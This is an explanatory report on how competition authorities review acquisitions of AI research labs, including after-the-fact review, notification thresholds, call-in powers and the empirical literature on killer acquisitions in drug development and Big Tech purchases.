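# Reviewing acquisitions of AI research labs after the fact

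## How acquisitions are reviewed, before and after they close

In January 2014 Google confirmed that it had bought DeepMind, a British artificial intelligence start-up. Google did not disclose the price, but AFP's *Google buys artificial intelligence firm DeepMind* (2014) cited reports of $400 million to $500 million. No competition authority seems to have examined the purchase, though the evidence for this is only a post on the forum LessWrong, *Should we break up Google DeepMind*, which attributes the lack of review to the lab's low revenue.

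Merger control is the legal process by which an authority examines an acquisition and may approve it, approve it with conditions, or block it. Large technology companies have bought many of the leading AI labs, or hired away their staff, often with little or no such examination, which raises the question of whether regulators misjudged these deals. A deal may have harmed competition, and it may also have weakened the lab's independence and its safety governance, meaning the people, rules and powers that decide whether an AI system is safe enough to build, release or use. These two possibilities need separate answers, because evidence about prices and rival products is relevant to competition but hardly at all to who inside a lab can stop a release.

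### From notification to decision

A notification threshold is the deal size or turnover (annual sales) above which a company must report an acquisition before closing it. In the United States, the thresholds come from the Hart-Scott-Rodino Act of 1976 (HSR). If a deal meets them, the companies notify the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the Justice Department, then wait 30 days unless the agencies end the wait early, according to the law firm Lewis Rice's *FTC Increases HSR Thresholds and Filing Fees for 2026* (2026). The European Commission, which enforces EU competition law, also requires advance notice.

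In the United Kingdom, by contrast, most companies can close a deal without notifying the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), although digital firms that the CMA has given "strategic market status" must report some of theirs. CMA staff scan the news and other sources for unreported mergers and take candidates to a committee that meets weekly, according to the agency's guidance on this work.

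The CMA's procedural guide, *Mergers* (2025), divides an investigation into two phases. In phase 1, which normally lasts up to 40 working days, officials decide whether there is a realistic prospect that the merger will cause a "substantial lessening of competition" in a UK market. If there is, they must send the deal to phase 2, unless the companies offer remedies that resolve the problem or an exception applies, such as the market being too small to justify further investigation. In phase 2, a group of independent experts investigates in depth and decides whether a substantial lessening is more likely than not. The difference between these standards matters for start-ups, because a purchase with a one-in-three chance of harming competition would probably be sent to phase 2 and then cleared.

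The group can clear the deal, clear it with remedies, or prohibit it. A remedy may be a divestiture (the sale of a business or asset to restore competition) or a behavioural remedy (a promise about future conduct that the authority accepts in return for clearance). American agencies work through similar stages, issuing a "second request" for documents if they still have concerns after the first 30 days, but they must persuade a federal judge to stop a deal from closing. The EU words its test differently, asking whether the merger would significantly impede effective competition.

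To decide whether a deal lessens competition, an authority must compare it with the counterfactual, an estimate of what would have happened without the deal. When two supermarket chains merge, the counterfactual is usually that they would have kept competing as before. A lab with no product might have become a serious rival or run out of money, and the outcome of the case may depend on which of these the authority believes.

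The authority also needs a theory of harm, an account of how the deal would damage competition. Several such theories concern nascent competitors, young companies that might become serious rivals of the buyer. In a killer acquisition, the buyer purchases the target to stop its project and protect existing profits. The UK's contribution to the OECD's *Theories of Harm for Digital Mergers* (2023) also describes a "reverse-killer" acquisition, in which the buyer keeps the target's project but reduces its own efforts, since any sales it loses to the newcomer now go to a company it owns. In the UK's view, such a merger can substantially lessen competition even if the newcomer would probably have failed, because the threat of entry was already pushing the incumbent to innovate. The same paper acknowledges that many purchases of potential rivals by large digital firms are harmless or good for consumers,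 and that the prospect of being bought encourages people to found start-ups.

The European Commission added killer acquisitions to its merger guidelines in December 2026, and the new guidelines apply to deals notified from 1 January 2027, The Brussels Times reported in *New EU merger rules target "killer acquisitions" and market power threats* (2026). They govern how the Commission assesses the mergers it reviews, but it may never review a lab's sale.

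### Low revenue and the thresholds

A research lab can be worth hundreds of millions of dollars for its people and ideas but sell almost nothing, so its acquisition may not meet review thresholds based on turnover. When the chip maker Nvidia agreed to buy Run:ai, an AI start-up, for $700 million, the deal did not meet the EU thresholds because Run:ai's revenues were "negligible", according to the Commission's announcement in EU Reporter's *Artificial intelligence*.

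The American test starts with the price, which should catch such deals, but for some deals it also considers the size of the companies. The minimum deal size rose to $133.9 million on 17 February 2026, according to the law firm Skadden's *FTC Announces 2026 HSR Notification Thresholds and Filing Fees* (2026). Between that figure and $535.5 million, a filing is generally due only when the larger company has at least $267.8 million in sales or assets and the smaller has at least $26.8 million, according to Hughes Hubbard's *FTC Announces New HSR Thresholds*.

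Take a lab with no sales and $10 million in assets that sells for $500 million. The buyer is big enough, the lab is not, and nobody has to file. At $540 million they would have to, whatever the lab's size, unless an exemption applied. A lab that had just banked a large funding round would probably have the assets to qualify at the lower price too. (The agencies raise these figures each year with gross national product, so the 2014 figures were lower and the sum is no guide to DeepMind's own case.)

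In Britain the CMA has jurisdiction if the target's UK turnover exceeds £100 million, which a young lab's will not. It can also rely on a "share of supply" test, which is met if the merging businesses together supply or acquire at least 25% of some kind of goods or services in the UK, the merger adds to that share, and one of them has UK turnover above £10 million. The CMA has interpreted this test flexibly. When the drug company Roche bought Spark Therapeutics, a gene therapy firm, the CMA found the test satisfied partly by counting the patents the two had obtained. The CMA may lose this flexibility. In January 2026 the government proposed a closed list of criteria for measuring share of supply, and it confirmed the reform in May, with legislation still to follow, according to The Global Legal Post's *United Kingdom*.

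A newer "hybrid" test matters more for AI labs. It covers a deal in which one party has at least a 33% share of supply and UK turnover above £350 million, and the other has some connection to the UK. The target's sales don't matter, and the two need not compete. Google would meet this test today if it bought a lab like DeepMind, because of its share of British web search, but the test did not exist when it bought DeepMind in 2014.

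Companies can also use a reverse acquihire, in which they hire a start-up's key staff and license its technology without buying the start-up itself. The law firm WilmerHale explains in *FTC Eyeing Acquihire Transactions in Tech Industry* that a hiring agreement with a non-exclusive licence may fall outside the purchases of assets or voting shares that companies must report under HSR. In January 2026, the FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, said the agency was examining whether some of these deals had broken the rule against structuring a transaction to avoid notification.

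British law is looser about the form a deal takes. The CMA can treat a group of employees and their know-how as an "enterprise", as it did in 2024 when it reviewed Microsoft's hiring of the Inflection team. The buyer doesn't need a majority stake either. Board seats, or a contract on which the target depends, can be enough if they give the buyer "material influence" over the target's commercial policy, and the CMA does not have to show that the buyer used it. The government's closed lists would also cover material influence.

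### Reviewing a deal that has closed

After-the-fact review means any examination of an acquisition once it has closed, and the phrase covers quite different activities. Economists carry out merger retrospectives, which compare what happened after a merger with what would probably have happened without it and have no legal force. An authority may bring a legal challenge, in which it must prove to the standard of a court or tribunal that the deal broke the law. An authority or court may also order the buyer to reverse the deal, usually by divestiture. A challenge can succeed without such an order, because a promise about future conduct may settle the matter, and because the target's staff and code may be so mixed into the buyer's that there is little left to sell.

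The United States gives its authorities the most time, with no fixed deadline for the government to sue. Section 7 of the Clayton Act prohibits acquisitions that may substantially lessen competition, and in 1957 the Supreme Court ruled against the chemical company du Pont over General Motors shares it had bought some forty years earlier. A deal that cleared the HSR waiting period can still be challenged, and so, as WilmerHale points out, can one that was too small to report. Because HSR is a rule about notice, a lab's sale that falls below its thresholds can lawfully close without a filing and still be challenged later, though an agency that received no filing may take a long time to notice that it has a case.

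In the UK, the Enterprise Act 2002 gives the CMA four months after closing to send a completed merger to phase 2 or, if the companies kept the deal quiet, four months after the main facts become public. The CMA can extend the period in some circumstances, such as when a company fails to answer a formal request for information. It can make the buyer hold the acquired business separate during the investigation and may prohibit the deal, as Chambers' *Merger Control 2026* (2026) describes. If the business has lost competitive potential in the meantime, the CMA may require the buyer to sell more than it bought, according to the law firm Osborne Clarke's *Competition, antitrust and trade*.

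The CMA's predecessor, the Office of Fair Trading, could already open a case that nobody had notified if the deal might fall within the thresholds, UK officials told the OECD. So in January 2014 Britain could have reviewed the DeepMind sale without a request from Google, but only if the lab, which had little revenue, met a test based on turnover or share of supply.

### Deals below the European thresholds

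Under Article 22 of the EU Merger Regulation, a national authority can refer a deal to the Commission, even one below the EU's thresholds. The authority must ask within 15 working days of the notification or of learning about the deal. In 2021 the Commission began inviting referrals of deals that met no threshold anywhere in the EU, and it used this approach to take up the gene-sequencing company Illumina's purchase of Grail, a developer of cancer tests. In September 2024 the Court of Justice annulled the Commission's decisions to accept that case. The Commission cannot use Article 22 for a deal that meets neither EU nor national thresholds, as the law firm A&O Shearman explains in *Illumina/GRAIL*.

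Two ways around the ruling remain at the referral stage. First, a country with no merger control can still refer a deal to the European Commission. In July 2025 the EU's General Court upheld the Commission's broad discretion to accept such a case from Luxembourg, according to Debevoise's *Post-Illumina/Grail* (2025). The second way, which matters more for AI, is through call-in powers. Weil's *Catch me if you can* defines these as national authorities' discretion to review transactions below their standard thresholds. The argument is that a deal a country calls in falls within its merger law, so the country may refer it. Italy called in and referred Nvidia's purchase of Run:ai, which the Commission cleared.

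Nvidia went to court anyway. According to the official notice on EUR-Lex, it argues that the Italian power is loosely defined, discretionary and used after the event, so a referral based on it breaches the Illumina judgment. The General Court heard the arguments in March 2026 and had not ruled by mid-June, when Boyce (2026) reported on the case in *Nvidia defeat would be 'huge headache' for merger call-ins, Irish official says*. Nine EU countries then had call-in powers and another twelve were due to get them. Geoffrey Gray, a member of the Irish competition authority, warned that if Nvidia won, several national authorities might review the same deal at different times. The powers have spread much faster than their use has grown. Gray said that nearly every country that had them, except Italy, had used them only once.

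Call-in powers have deadlines too (six months after closing in Italy). In Towercast (2023), the Court of Justice held that a national authority may apply Article 102 of the EU treaty, the ban on abuse of a dominant position, to an acquisition that escaped merger review. Merger deadlines do not apply to such a case. Morrison Foerster's *Illumina Grail* lists this among the options left to national regulators. Article 102 is narrower than merger control here, because the buyer must already be dominant and the authority must show that the purchase itself was an abuse.

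The LessWrong writer wants regulators to review the DeepMind purchase now. It is too late to do so under British merger law, because the four-month deadline passed in 2014, and too late for a referral under Article 22 of the EU Merger Regulation. An American suit under section 7 of the Clayton Act is still possible in principle. So is an abuse-of-dominance case in an EU country, if Google was dominant in a market that the purchase affected.

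### Safety as a ground for intervention

None of these powers is specifically for protecting a lab's safety governance. The CMA can accept or impose a remedy only where it has found a competition concern, so it could not make a buyer's offer to keep a lab's safety board intact a condition of clearance unless the offer also fixed a competition problem. Ministers can intervene in British mergers on public interest grounds, but these are limited to media plurality, the stability of the financial system and the ability to deal with public health emergencies. A separate Act now covers national security. The Secretary of State could add another ground by secondary legislation but has not done so for AI safety.

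A seller who cares about safety therefore has to bargain for protection in the terms of the sale. One form of protection is an independence commitment, a binding arrangement, such as reserved board seats or a separate legal entity, that limits the buyer's control over the lab. DeepMind's leaders spent years after the 2014 sale trying to get one from Google.

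## Drug projects that were bought and dropped

It is easiest to check whether authorities have allowed harmful acquisitions in industries where outsiders can see what happened to the project a company bought, such as drug development. Each candidate drug has a name, a target disease and a trial record that continues after the drug is sold. Cunningham, Ederer and Ma (2021), in *Killer Acquisitions*, used these records to look for purchases meant to end a rival's project. Their paper gave the practice its name, and much of the later concern about technology companies buying start-ups stems from it.

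In the early 2000s, the drug company Questcor had a US monopoly on one type of hormone drug with Acthar, a treatment for infantile spasms and other rare conditions. A synthetic competitor, Synacthen, entered development for the American market a few years later. Questcor bought the US rights to Synacthen in 2013 and never developed it. The FTC argued in a complaint that the purchase had removed an emerging competitor to Questcor's monopoly.

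### Why the buyer gains less from finishing

Suppose an incumbent sells the only drug for a disease and earns 100 from it. A start-up has a competing drug that is sure to work but would cost another 20 to finish. If the start-up launches it, the two companies will earn 40 each. If the incumbent owned both drugs, it would earn 110, because most sales of the new drug would replace sales of the old one.

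The start-up finishes the drug because spending 20 raises its earnings from nothing to 40. If the incumbent owned the project, it would not finish the drug, because spending the same 20 would raise its earnings only from 100 to 110. Economists call this the replacement effect, which Kenneth Arrow described in 1962.

The incumbent still wants to own the project. It earns 40 if the start-up launches and 100 if nobody does, so it gains by buying the project for anything under 60 and dropping the drug. The start-up expects a profit of 20 and will accept anything above that. At a price of 30, the start-up sells and the incumbent drops the drug, which leaves the start-up 10 better off and the incumbent 30 better off.

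| | Incumbent | Start-up | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start-up stays independent and launches | 40 | 20 | 60 |
| Incumbent buys and drops the drug | 70 | 30 | 100 |
| Incumbent buys and finishes the drug | 60 | 30 | 90 |

Both companies prefer the middle row. Patients get neither the new drug nor the lower prices that competition would have brought.

More generally, let *S* be the start-up's gain from a successful launch (40 here), *B* the buyer's gain (10), *p* and *q* their respective chances of success, and *k* the cost of finishing. Ignoring any scrap value, the start-up finishes the drug when *pS* is greater than *k*, and the buyer does when *qB* is greater than *k*. If success is certain, a purchase stops the drug's development when finishing costs between 10 and 40. Below 10 either owner would finish it, and above 40 neither would. A large company may be better at running trials,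 which raises *q* and works against the replacement effect. In this example, the buyer would have to be more than four times as likely to succeed as the start-up to have a stronger incentive to finish.

It follows that a buyer has no reason to kill a new drug that doesn't compete with its own, since it would lose no sales to it. The motive should be weaker when the buyer's drug already has many competitors, because the new drug would take many of its sales from those rivals, and when the buyer's patent is about to expire, because cheap copies will soon destroy the profits anyway.

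### Following the projects

Cunningham and colleagues tested these predictions with Pharmaprojects, a commercial database that tracks drugs intended for the American market from early research to launch or abandonment. Their main sample holds 16,015 projects that 4,637 companies started between 1989 and 2010. In an early draft they gave the number as more than 35,000, which fits the 35,712 projects in their data when those with no recorded activity after the start are included. They report consistent results for the larger set.

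About 22% of the projects in the main sample were started by a firm that another company later bought. A purchase counted as overlapping if the buyer already had a drug or project in the same therapeutic class (one of 230 disease categories, such as high blood pressure) that worked by the same biological mechanism (such as blocking calcium channels). Nearly a quarter of the acquired projects overlapped in this way.

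Companies seldom announce that they have given up on a drug, and only 14% of the projects have a reported termination. The researchers therefore recorded whether each project had any development event in each year, such as a new trial, a patent application or a note that work was continuing. They then compared projects that overlapped with the buyer's own, after the purchase, with projects whose buyer had nothing similar. This comparison keeps the disruption that any purchase may cause out of the estimate. They also compared each project with its own earlier record and with drugs of the same age and type.

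After a purchase, projects with no overlap had a 17.5% chance of a development event in a given year. Overlapping projects had a 13.4% chance, which is 4.1 percentage points, or 23.4%, lower. The two groups had looked alike before the purchase. Overlapping projects were also 14.9 points more likely to show no further activity, on a base of about 71%. Excluding these inactive projects from the sample eliminated the gap in development events. This suggests that buyers stopped projects outright, since slower work would have left a gap among the remaining projects.

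The pattern broadly matches the model. The yearly chance of an event fell by 6.5 percentage points where few similar drugs were on sale, and did not fall significantly where there were more. The difference between those two results is only weakly significant. A buyer whose patent had less than five years to run was less likely to stop the project, but this result rests on a small sample and depends on how the analysis controls for a drug's age. Overlapping companies were also more likely to buy in the first place. This effect was large when they were compared with randomly chosen companies, and about a third of that size when they were compared with companies that had a similar number of projects.

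"Killer Acquisitions" uses this gap to estimate the number of kills. It assumes that overlapping purchases are a mixture of kills, after which development stops, and ordinary purchases, which continue at the 17.5% rate. For the average to be 13.4%, 23.4% of overlapping purchases must be kills. Since 22.7% of acquired projects overlap, kills make up 5.3% of all acquisitions, or about 46 a year. If ordinary purchases would have continued at 19.9%, the rate for projects that nobody bought, the estimate rises to 7.4%, or 63 a year. A separate calculation from the projects that went silent gives a lower figure of 29 a year, about 3.4%.

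"Killer Acquisitions" calls its 5.3% to 7.4% range conservative, because a company might do a little work on a drug before killing it, and because a buyer with a similar drug ought to be better at finishing one. But the calculation attributes the whole gap to buyers wanting to suppress a competitor, so the range is too high if part of the gap has another cause.

### Deals just under the threshold

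Deal sizes provide the evidence that comes closest to showing intent. Small drug developers seldom have enough assets to trigger an American filing unless the price exceeds the higher HSR threshold, which was $200 million in 2000. Among deals priced within 5% of that threshold, only overlapping purchases cluster just below it.

Projects just below the threshold also fared worse. Only 1.8% of them reached the market, compared with 9.1% of those just above it, and 94.6% were discontinued, compared with 83.3%. The same comparison at a made-up threshold of $150 million in 2000 dollars showed no significant difference.

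The percentages are consistent with only one launch among 56 projects below the line and six among 66 above it, so two or three more successes would have changed the result. The clustering is stronger evidence, because every buyer would like to avoid the paperwork but only buyers with an overlap seem to have arranged their prices to do so. Some of them may have meant the deal honestly and feared a slow investigation, but the deals that most needed review were still the most likely to avoid it.

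### Other reasons to drop a drug

Critics mostly accept the gap but dispute its cause. Two law journal articles, *Killing Innovation?* (Madl, 2020) and *"Killer Acquisitions" Reexamined* (Barnett, 2023), set out the main alternative explanations. Both understate the effect by quoting one of the original paper's estimates as a 3.7% fall. The estimate is a fall of 3.7 percentage points from a yearly rate of about 18%, or roughly a fifth.

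Madl's leading alternative explanation is that buyers want a backup. Most drugs fail in trials, so a company with one candidate may buy another of the same kind, watch both and drop the weaker. Dropped projects would then be more common among overlapping purchases even if no buyer planned to suppress a drug. Cunningham and colleagues tested a related idea, that buyers of companies with several drugs keep only the best. They looked at acquired companies that had just one drug and found a larger fall, of 12.1 points. That test doesn't rule out the backup explanation, because a buyer with a backup is choosing between the target's drug and its own.

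The competition and patent results bear more directly on the backup explanation. A backup is much more useful to a company whose own candidate is still in trials than to one whose drug is already on sale. There is also no obvious reason for backups to disappoint more often when the market has few competitors or the buyer's patent has many years left.

Choosing the better drug can also harm competition. In the worked example, the buyer drops a drug that works because a second product would add only 10 to its profits. A company that keeps the better of two good drugs may be making the same calculation. Madl accepts that competition suffers if the dropped drug would also have won approval.

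She also points out that a buyer sees trial data for two similar drugs. Together, the data may reveal a side effect of the mechanism itself, or show that an apparent benefit was chance, and the buyer may sensibly stop both. The original study can't rule this out because it covers only the drug that was bought, not the buyer's own.

They tested whether buyers wanted the target's science or its scientists. Drugs that buyers started after a purchase were no more chemically similar to the acquired drug than those they had started before it, and buyers were no more likely to cite its patents. Only 22% of the target's inventors went to work for the buyer, and those who did produced 30% fewer patents than before, compared with a drop of less than 10% for inventors who went elsewhere. Madl finds these measures too narrow because a buyer may learn which approaches fail, and patents wouldn't show this.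 She adds that inventors are mostly chemists whose work is over by the time a drug enters trials. Her objection is reasonable, but nobody has shown that this hidden reuse is common enough to produce the gap.

Prices are also disputed. If buyers were picking up projects that were already failing, they should have paid less than usual, and they did not. Barnett draws the opposite conclusion from the same figures, arguing that a company protecting a monopoly should be willing to pay extra, which overlapping buyers didn't do either. But in the paper's model, the buyer pays only what the project is worth to an independent owner, which is 20 in the example, and an outsider with no competing drug would pay the same. The buyer pays a premium only if the seller can bargain for part of the buyer's 60. Price data therefore cannot establish the buyers' motive, though they suggest that founders with overlapping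 projects got little extra for them.

The overlap measure is rough. Albert, in *"Killer Acquisitions" in the Pharmaceutical Industry*, notes that patients may switch between two classes of antidepressant that work by different mechanisms, and that a pill and an injection with the same mechanism may not compete at all. Some purchases counted as harmless may therefore have removed a competitor, and some counted as overlapping may have involved drugs that served different patients.

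Even if "Killer Acquisitions" is right about motive, the loss of medicines may be modest. The paper estimates that about 13 more projects a year would continue if acquired projects that overlap with the buyer's drugs were developed at the same rate as projects nobody bought. Most of these would fail later. Barnett cites a 13.8% success rate from first human trials to approval, which implies fewer than two approved drugs, and he reports Madl's estimate of zero or one a year. The paper instead compares its 13 projects with the Orphan Drug Act, an expensive American subsidy for rare-disease research that produced roughly 25 extra trials a year. Patients need approved drugs, so Madl's figure is closer to what they lose. One drug a year could still matter a good deal, because development falls most in markets with few alternatives.

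### A second look from Europe

Buccirossi, Marrazzo and colleagues (2024), in *Ex-post evaluation*, came closest to repeating the exercise. Working for the European Commission, they collected 6,315 pharmaceutical transactions from 2014 to 2018, including mergers, licences and research agreements, and could identify the drugs involved in 3,193. Of those, 240 brought together two projects for the same disease with the same mechanism, and in 183 of these, development of at least one overlapping drug later stopped.

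The team then excluded deals where a drug was stopped for a credible technical or safety reason, and deals where the companies had dropped both drugs. The second exclusion removes most of the cases that Madl's shared side effects would explain. Together, the exclusions left 92 deals, and a closer reading of about half of them ruled out three more. In the remaining 89, or 37% of the overlapping deals, a drug was stopped and public records showed no clear technical reason.

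For mergers alone, 19 of 490 deals (3.8%) contained such a stop. The team considers this remarkably close to the 3.4% that Cunningham and colleagues derived from silent projects. Some of that closeness is probably luck. The European count includes drugs that the buyer already owned and then stopped, and an unexplained stop does not prove that the buyer meant to prevent competition. But the study does find the pattern in later data, using a different method and excluding the most obvious innocent cases.

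The study also shows how hard it is to prove that a particular deal was a killer acquisition. Public information did not establish one in any of the 89 deals. The team tried a statistical model to find features that distinguished suspicious deals, such as the number of competitors or the stage of each drug, but the result was inconclusive. They concluded that an authority would need the companies' internal documents.

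They did not find the clustering below the American threshold. This is weak evidence against it, because their data skew towards larger deals and they used a $50 million threshold, while the original test used $200 million.

Most of the 89 deals were not mergers. They included an average of 3.4 mergers, 5.2 licensing deals and 7.4 research agreements a year. A merger authority might never hear of a licence, though the team was also least able to tell who controlled the drug after a licence or research agreement. Economists and lawyers discussed the study at the European Commission's *Online expert workshop* (2025), where one of the two panels covered the legal forms such deals take and whether authorities can detect them.

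Where authorities did examine an overlap, they seem to have understood it. Buccirossi and colleagues reviewed five drug deals that the Commission had examined and judged that it had correctly assessed the risk that a buyer would drop a competing drug, though they suggested a better way to design remedies. In 2017, for example, Johnson & Johnson bought Actelion when each had an insomnia drug of the same new type in mid-stage trials. The Commission expected Johnson & Johnson to be able to delay or drop one of them. It cleared the deal after the company agreed to limit its stake in the firm taking over Actelion's drug and to give its partner on the other drug the final say over development. Albert describes a similar intervention in the United States in 2019, when the FTC made Bristol-Myers Squibb's purchase of Celgene conditional on the sale of a leading psoriasis drug. Five cases in a study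 that the Commission paid for are weak evidence for a general conclusion, but they fit the clustering evidence, and the problem seems to lie in the deals that authorities never saw.

Even if authorities had seen these deals, they would not always have stopped them. On the original paper's figures, 23% to 33% of overlapping purchases are kills, so at least two-thirds are not. (Barnett's warning that 92% to 95% of deals are innocent refers to all acquisitions, most of which no authority would suspect.) An authority that knew only of the overlap would therefore have to clear the deal under a more-likely-than-not standard, unless it found a different kind of harm, such as higher prices once one company sold both drugs. Patients might then lose a competing drug in a quarter to a third of cases.

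### What a ban would change

So far the start-up in the example has had enough money to finish its drug. In *Shelving or Developing?*, Fumagalli, Motta and Tarantino (2020) asked what happens when it doesn't. Suppose finishing costs 5 and nobody will lend the start-up that sum, so it can't launch the drug on its own. An incumbent that buys the project gains 10 by spending 5, so it finishes the drug. Patients then get a drug they would otherwise not have had, although they pay monopoly prices for it.

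Even so, leniency is not necessarily the best policy. In their model, a strict authority blocks purchases of start-ups that could have managed alone, which steers incumbents towards those that could not. This works only if the authority can tell the two apart, and a start-up that hopes to be bought has an incentive to claim it is short of money.

Founders may also respond to the rules before any deal takes place. Letina, Schmutzler and Seibel (2020) modelled how incumbents and start-ups choose research projects in *Killer Acquisitions and Beyond*. The prospect of a sale can make a project worth starting, so a ban on acquisitions changes which projects firms choose. In their model, a ban never increases innovation, and under some conditions it has no effect on it. An authority would have to weigh any loss of innovation against the competition that a ban preserves.

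The size of the loss depends on the price. At 20, the start-up in the example earns no more by selling than by launching, so it loses nothing under a ban. At 60, it earns three times as much by selling. The absence of a premium for overlapping projects suggests that real prices are nearer the lower end, though Cunningham and colleagues had prices only for deals where they were disclosed. They leave the overall effect on welfare open. They add that if founders do start projects in the hope of selling to an incumbent, many may choose close imitations of its existing drug, because the incumbent has most reason to buy those.

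### From drug projects to AI labs

The replacement effect can occur outside medicine. It requires a buyer with profits to protect, a project that threatens those profits, and more spending to finish the project. A large technology company buying an AI lab could meet those conditions.

The measurements are much harder to transfer to AI labs. A dropped drug project can be detected because each project is a separate item in a database, with a disease, a mechanism and stages that outsiders can date. An AI lab is a team whose owner can move researchers from long-term work to products, or from a competing system to a feature of the owner's product. The lab will still exist, perhaps with more staff and a bigger budget, so a study built like this one would record continued development.

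Buccirossi and colleagues encountered a mild form of the problem when companies kept developing a drug but switched it to another disease. They could detect the switch because the trial registry lists the condition each trial treats. AI labs have no equivalent public registry of what their researchers work on. A change in a lab's safety governance would be even harder to detect this way, since it could happen while every project continued.

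Some of the tests would also mean something different for AI labs. Few inventors followed their drugs to the buyer, which counted against the idea that companies were buying talent. With an AI lab, the staff are often the main thing the buyer wants, so their arrival would be weak evidence of whether it also wanted to eliminate a competitor. Cunningham and colleagues list the value of skilled staff, weaker patents and scarce data as obstacles to repeating their work in technology. Patents also affect the motive. Barnett argues that a drug patent can keep others out for years, while software companies can often design around one, so buying a single start-up may not hold off the next. Cunningham and colleagues could detect a gap of four percentage points in a yearly rate across 16,000 drug projects, but large companies have bought far too few AI labs for a gap that size to be detectable.

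## What large samples of technology acquisitions show

The biggest technology firms have bought few AI labs but hundreds of other small companies. Economists have used these purchases to study what became of the products, how rivals and investors responded, and whether the staff stayed. The evidence on staff is the most relevant to a research lab, but the most detailed study of staff covers biotechnology, not software.

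### What the biggest firms bought

*Merger Policy in Digital Markets* (Argentesi, Buccirossi and colleagues, 2019) lists almost 300 companies that Amazon, Facebook and Google bought between 2008 and 2018, and sorts them by what their products did. Nearly 60% of the companies were four years old or younger when they were bought. Most sold something that complemented the buyer's products, so few of these deals look like the purchase of a direct competitor.

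A buyer can still weaken its rivals by acquiring a complementary product that they could have used to improve their own services. The categories also describe each company at the time of its sale, and a young company that sells a complement may later become a competitor. The team did not track all 300 companies after their sales and relied on case studies of Instagram and Waze to assess outcomes.

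The FTC's *Non-HSR Reported Acquisitions by Select Technology Platforms, 2010–2019* (2021) has better data, because the agency could compel the companies to answer. In February 2020 it ordered Alphabet (Google's parent), Amazon, Apple, Facebook and Microsoft to describe the deals they had closed over the decade without an HSR filing. Staff checked the replies against four commercial databases.

The five firms reported 819 deals, not counting financial investments and the smallest purchases. The FTC classed 101 of these as "hiring events", in which the firm hired, within a year, at least a quarter of the non-sales staff of another company or of one of that company's divisions or research groups. Large technology firms were therefore hiring teams from other companies well before the recent deals with AI start-ups.

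Excluding hiring events and patent purchases, 616 deals were worth $1 million or more. About 65% of these cost less than $25 million. Ninety-four exceeded the HSR minimum deal size but needed no filing, either because one of the companies was too small or because an exemption applied. One exemption covers foreign companies with little American business, but 63 of the 94 deals had American targets. Some of these were probably similar to the example of the $500 million lab with no sales and few assets. Another nine deals would have exceeded the minimum if the price had included the deferred pay that buyers promised to founders and key employees.

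The FTC drew no conclusions about the thresholds and published only combined totals, to protect confidential information. Outsiders therefore cannot tell how many of the 94 targets were nascent competitors, or what happened to them.

### Products that disappear

Gautier and Lamesch (2021), in *Mergers in the digital economy*, took the 175 companies that the same five firms bought from 2015 to 2017 and checked in September 2019 whether each product was still on offer. They counted a product as discontinued if the firm had announced its closure, taken down its website, or stopped selling or supporting it. The buyers had discontinued 60% of the products, mostly within a year, and kept 27% running. The other cases were unclear.

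Products from younger companies were more likely to be discontinued. Products in the buyer's core business were also about 20 percentage points more likely to be discontinued, as one would expect if buyers were removing competitors. But Gautier and Lamesch say their data cannot distinguish this motive from other explanations.

A buyer may close a product for several innocent reasons. The product may have failed, or the buyer may have wanted the technology for a product of its own. Sometimes the buyer mainly wants the staff, which is known as an acquihire. Benkert, Letina and Liu (2025), in *Startup Acquisitions*, give the example of Drop.io, a popular file-sharing service that Facebook bought in 2010 and promptly closed, giving its chief executive a new job.

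A product's closure is only weak evidence that the purchase was a killer acquisition. Suppose that 5% of purchases are killer acquisitions, which is near the low end of the estimate for drugs, and that buyers close 58% of the other products for ordinary reasons. Out of 1,000 purchases, there would be 50 killer acquisitions and 551 ordinary closures, or about 60% closed in total, which matches the observed rate. The chance that a closed product was a killer acquisition would then be one in twelve, compared with one in twenty for all purchases. A product that stays open is also weak evidence that the purchase was not a killer acquisition, because a buyer can keep a brand alive and stop developing it.

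The result for core businesses is a rough version of the drug study's comparison between overlapping and other purchases, but "core" is very broad. For Microsoft, it covers almost any business software and includes 26 of its 40 purchases. Buyers may also find it easiest to absorb technology into the products they know best, which would lead to the same closures.

Closures are common with other buyers too, though less so than with the five Big Tech companies. *Big Tech Acquisitions and Product Discontinuation* (Gautier and Maitry, 2024) cites a study of software start-ups by Eisfeld, in which buyers of all kinds stopped offering 57% of acquired products under their original brand, compared with 80% when the buyer was one of the five.

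Gautier and Maitry extended the earlier sample to 329 acquisitions from 2015 to 2021 and separated products that had disappeared without an announcement from the 40 whose closure was announced. They call these 40 companies "killed", but add that the label does not indicate the buyer's motive for the acquisition. Belonging to the buyer's main product group was the only factor that clearly made an announced closure more likely.

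Bottan and Gautier (2025), in *Tech Giants and Startup Acquisitions*, then looked among the announced closures for cases where the buyer may have been removing a competitor. They reasoned that such a buyer would have a similar product of its own and would close the acquired one quickly. They found enough information to check 36 closures. In nine of these, the buyer had a similar product and closed the acquired one in the year of the purchase or the year after.

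Nine of the 327 purchases in the data, about 3%, met both conditions of the test. Some of the nine may be innocent, since a firm with two similar products has an ordinary reason to drop one. The true number could also be higher, because the test left out 156 products that had vanished without an announcement. If a quarter of those met both conditions, as nine of the 36 tested did, the total would be nearer 15%. That is probably too high, because many of the products left out came from companies that the buyer wanted for their staff. The time limit also affects the count. It narrowly excludes Fleetsmith, which helped companies manage Apple devices. Apple bought Fleetsmith in 2020, closed it two years later and suggested its own similar service as one of the alternatives.

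*Trends in Big Tech's acquisition strategies* (Bottan and Gautier, 2025) has the nearest thing to a large sample of AI company acquisitions. It compares 56 AI companies that the five firms bought between 2015 and 2021 with the firms' purchases in all sectors over the same years.

| Outcome for the acquired product | AI companies (56) | All sectors (327) |
|---|---|---|
| Continued under its own name and website | 13% | 19% |
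| Moved into the buyer's own website | 5% | 12% |
| Vanished without an announcement | 73% | 48% |
| Closed with an announcement | 9% | 13% |
| Unknown | 0% | 9% |

The discontinuation rate was 82% for AI acquisitions and 61% overall. Part of the gap comes from the unknown cases, which occur only in the larger group. Excluding them raises the overall rate to 67%. Bottan and Gautier suggest that buyers of AI companies care more about the technology than the product, or that AI start-ups fail more often.

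The sample ends in 2021 because later purchases were too recent to judge, so the figures exclude deals made after the release of ChatGPT in late 2022. They also cover only products, which a research lab may not have.

### Effects on rivals

A purchase can harm competition even if the product survives. Affeldt and Kesler's *Competitors' Reactions to Big Tech Acquisitions* (2021) uses quarterly data from Google's Play Store between October 2015 and October 2019. It identifies 54 apps from companies that the five Big Tech firms had bought. The buyers dropped half of these apps. The rest became free but requested more access to users' personal data.

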